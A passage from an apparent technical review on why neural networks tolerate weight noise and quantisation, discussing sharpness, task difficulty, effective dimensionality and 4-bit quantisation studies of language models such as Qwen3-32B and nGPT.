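Their experiments are consistent with this. When they trained VGG-11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates and smaller batches led to lower sharpness and sensitivity. Local dimensionality fell while the training loss was approaching zero, but it later changed unpredictably and did not follow sharpness. Across 181 published vision transformers, networks with lower sharpness were generally less sensitive, but only after normalising for the scale of the weights and inputs. Even then, some MobileViT and FastViT models did not fit the trend.

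Flatness can therefore protect a network against both weight noise and small input disturbances without reducing the number of directions it uses. Sharpness-aware minimisation did lower dimensionality in Andriushchenko and colleagues' experiments, but this inequality doesn't explain why. Local dimensionality describes only the surroundings of a single input, and the participation ratio over a whole data set may behave differently.

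### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Robustness to weight noise also depends on the task. *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* trained networks with one hidden layer of 64 ReLU units to tell two classes of image apart. It used an easy and a hard pair of classes from both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, chosen by how alike the images looked. In MNIST, the easy pair was 0 and 7, and the hard pair was 7 and 9. The study trained networks from 100 random starting points, then damaged them without retraining.

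Networks trained on the easy pairs kept more of their accuracy when the researchers removed the smallest weights or added uniform random noise to the weights. Replacing every weight with +1 or −1, according to its sign, reduced accuracy to chance on the hard tasks but lowered it much less on the easy ones. Accuracy before these changes did not predict the difference. In a test of all pairs of digits, it was above 98% for every pair, but networks trained to tell 1 from 7 fell to about 50% after the replacement.

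Keeping only the signs of the weights makes them all the same size, so a weight that used to be negligible counts as much as any other. Flipping the signs of some of the originally smallest weights then improved accuracy, as did adding moderate noise before taking the signs. The researchers suggest that these changes suppress misleading signs among the small weights. Discarding the weights' sizes had already damaged these networks, so the improvement isn't evidence that weight noise helps ordinary networks.

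The network was more robust on the easy MNIST task even though its weights were smaller, which made the same noise relatively larger. The size of the weights therefore cannot explain the greater robustness on that task. On Fashion-MNIST, the easy-task weights were larger, which may have contributed to robustness.

The easy MNIST task also needed fewer directions in the weights. Networks stayed accurate on it when the researchers kept only the two largest singular values of each weight matrix, while the hard task required more singular values. Both tasks have two classes, so the number of classes cannot explain the difference.

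Across these two tasks, networks that needed fewer directions were more robust, but the difficulty of the task could explain both. When classes look very different, simple weights are enough to separate them, and the gaps between their scores can be wide. Comparing networks trained on different tasks therefore can't show that low dimensionality makes a network robust. For the same reason, a 10% accuracy loss on MNIST isn't equivalent to a 10% loss on CIFAR-10, even at the same noise strength.

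Robustness also depends on which layer is damaged. In DistilBERT, a small language model trained to find names in text, early layers were less robust than late ones. An error in an early layer passes through all the layers after it, which may amplify it.

### Quantised language models

Quantisation stores weights at low precision to save memory. Four bits, for example, allow at most 16 codes. The rounding errors resemble weight noise, except that most methods scale the spacing between allowed values to the size of the weights, so larger weights get larger errors. A network therefore gains little robustness by enlarging its outgoing weights, which makes quantisation a fairer test than noise of a fixed size.

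Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, rounded the weights in the attention and feed-forward layers of the language model Qwen3-32B to 4 bits. Average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 percentage points. The rounded matrices had a cosine similarity of about 0.996 with the originals, which corresponds to an error of roughly a tenth of the weights' size. An untrained copy with random weights had nearly the same rounding error, but by the last layer the error in its activations was 5.5 times as large as in the trained model. Training must therefore have made the model more robust in some way other than reducing the rounding error.

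Part of the explanation is how errors combine when a block adds its output to the vector it receives. If *d* is the error already in that vector and *e* is the error the block adds, the squared error afterwards is

|d|² + |e|² + 2 d·e

In the trained model, *e* tended to point against *d*, which made the last term negative. Over the first 48 of the 64 blocks, this cancelled about half of the squared error the blocks added. When Chen, Beyer and colleagues removed the cancellation in blocks 17 to 48, the final relative error nearly tripled. Their explanation does not involve effective dimensionality, and errors can oppose each other in any number of directions.

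*Normalized Architectures are Natively 4-Bit* (2026) attributes the robustness of nGPT, a transformer that keeps its vectors at a fixed length, to the alignment of its weights and activations. Individual weights, activations and their products had the same ratio of signal to rounding noise in nGPT as in an ordinary transformer. nGPT's advantage appeared when the products were added up. Its weights and activations were more strongly correlated, so the signal grew faster than the noise. That correlation has the same role as cos θ in the formula for the gap.

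Separation between scores also seems to matter in models that search for the best match to a query. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that quantisation tended to change the top result less often when a measure of separation was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.90 or stronger when activations were quantised as well as weights.

Some quantisation papers report a participation ratio that does not measure effective dimensionality. *ConQuR* (2026) computes it for a single activation vector *y*, as (Σ yᵢ²)² / Σ yᵢ⁴, to measure how evenly the vector is spread over the units. An even spread is better for rounding activations, because one very large entry would force the allowed values far apart. Rotating (2, 0, 0, 0) into (1, 1, 1, 1) raises this ratio from 1 to 4, but applying the same rotation to every activation vector would leave the eigenspectrum,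 and therefore the effective dimensionality, unchanged.

Quantisation can change measured dimensionality. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) found that 4-bit rounding raised the stable rank of the weight matrices in most layers of several language models. By contrast, *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025) found little change in a measure based on distances between points. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the measure averaged 5.86 over 60 articles before quantisation and 5.90 or 5.93 afterwards, depending on the method. Neither result shows whether models with lower effective dimensionality suffer less from quantisation.

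Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) came closest to such a test in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*. They trained 108 small language models, with 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embeddings, and quantised them. They used singular values to compute the effective rank of each model's unembedding matrix. This matrix turns the last layer's activations into a score for every possible next token. Among the smallest models, a lower effective rank almost always went with a higher loss after quantisation. The pattern had a few exceptions at 28 million parameters and was inconsistent at 75 million.

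If low rank protected a model, we would expect the opposite, but the training settings confound the comparison. The smallest models trained with weak weight decay had an extremely low effective rank, and they performed well before quantisation and very badly afterwards. The weak weight decay could have caused both the low rank and the fragility. Stronger weight decay raised the effective rank of this matrix but lowered the rank of weight matrices in Galanti and colleagues' image classifiers.

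Kulkarni and colleagues also measured the effective rank of the last layer's activations, which is closer to the effective dimensionality of the network's representations. This rank varied much less between models than the rank of the unembedding matrix did, so these models provide little evidence about whether lower-dimensional activations make quantisation more or less harmful.
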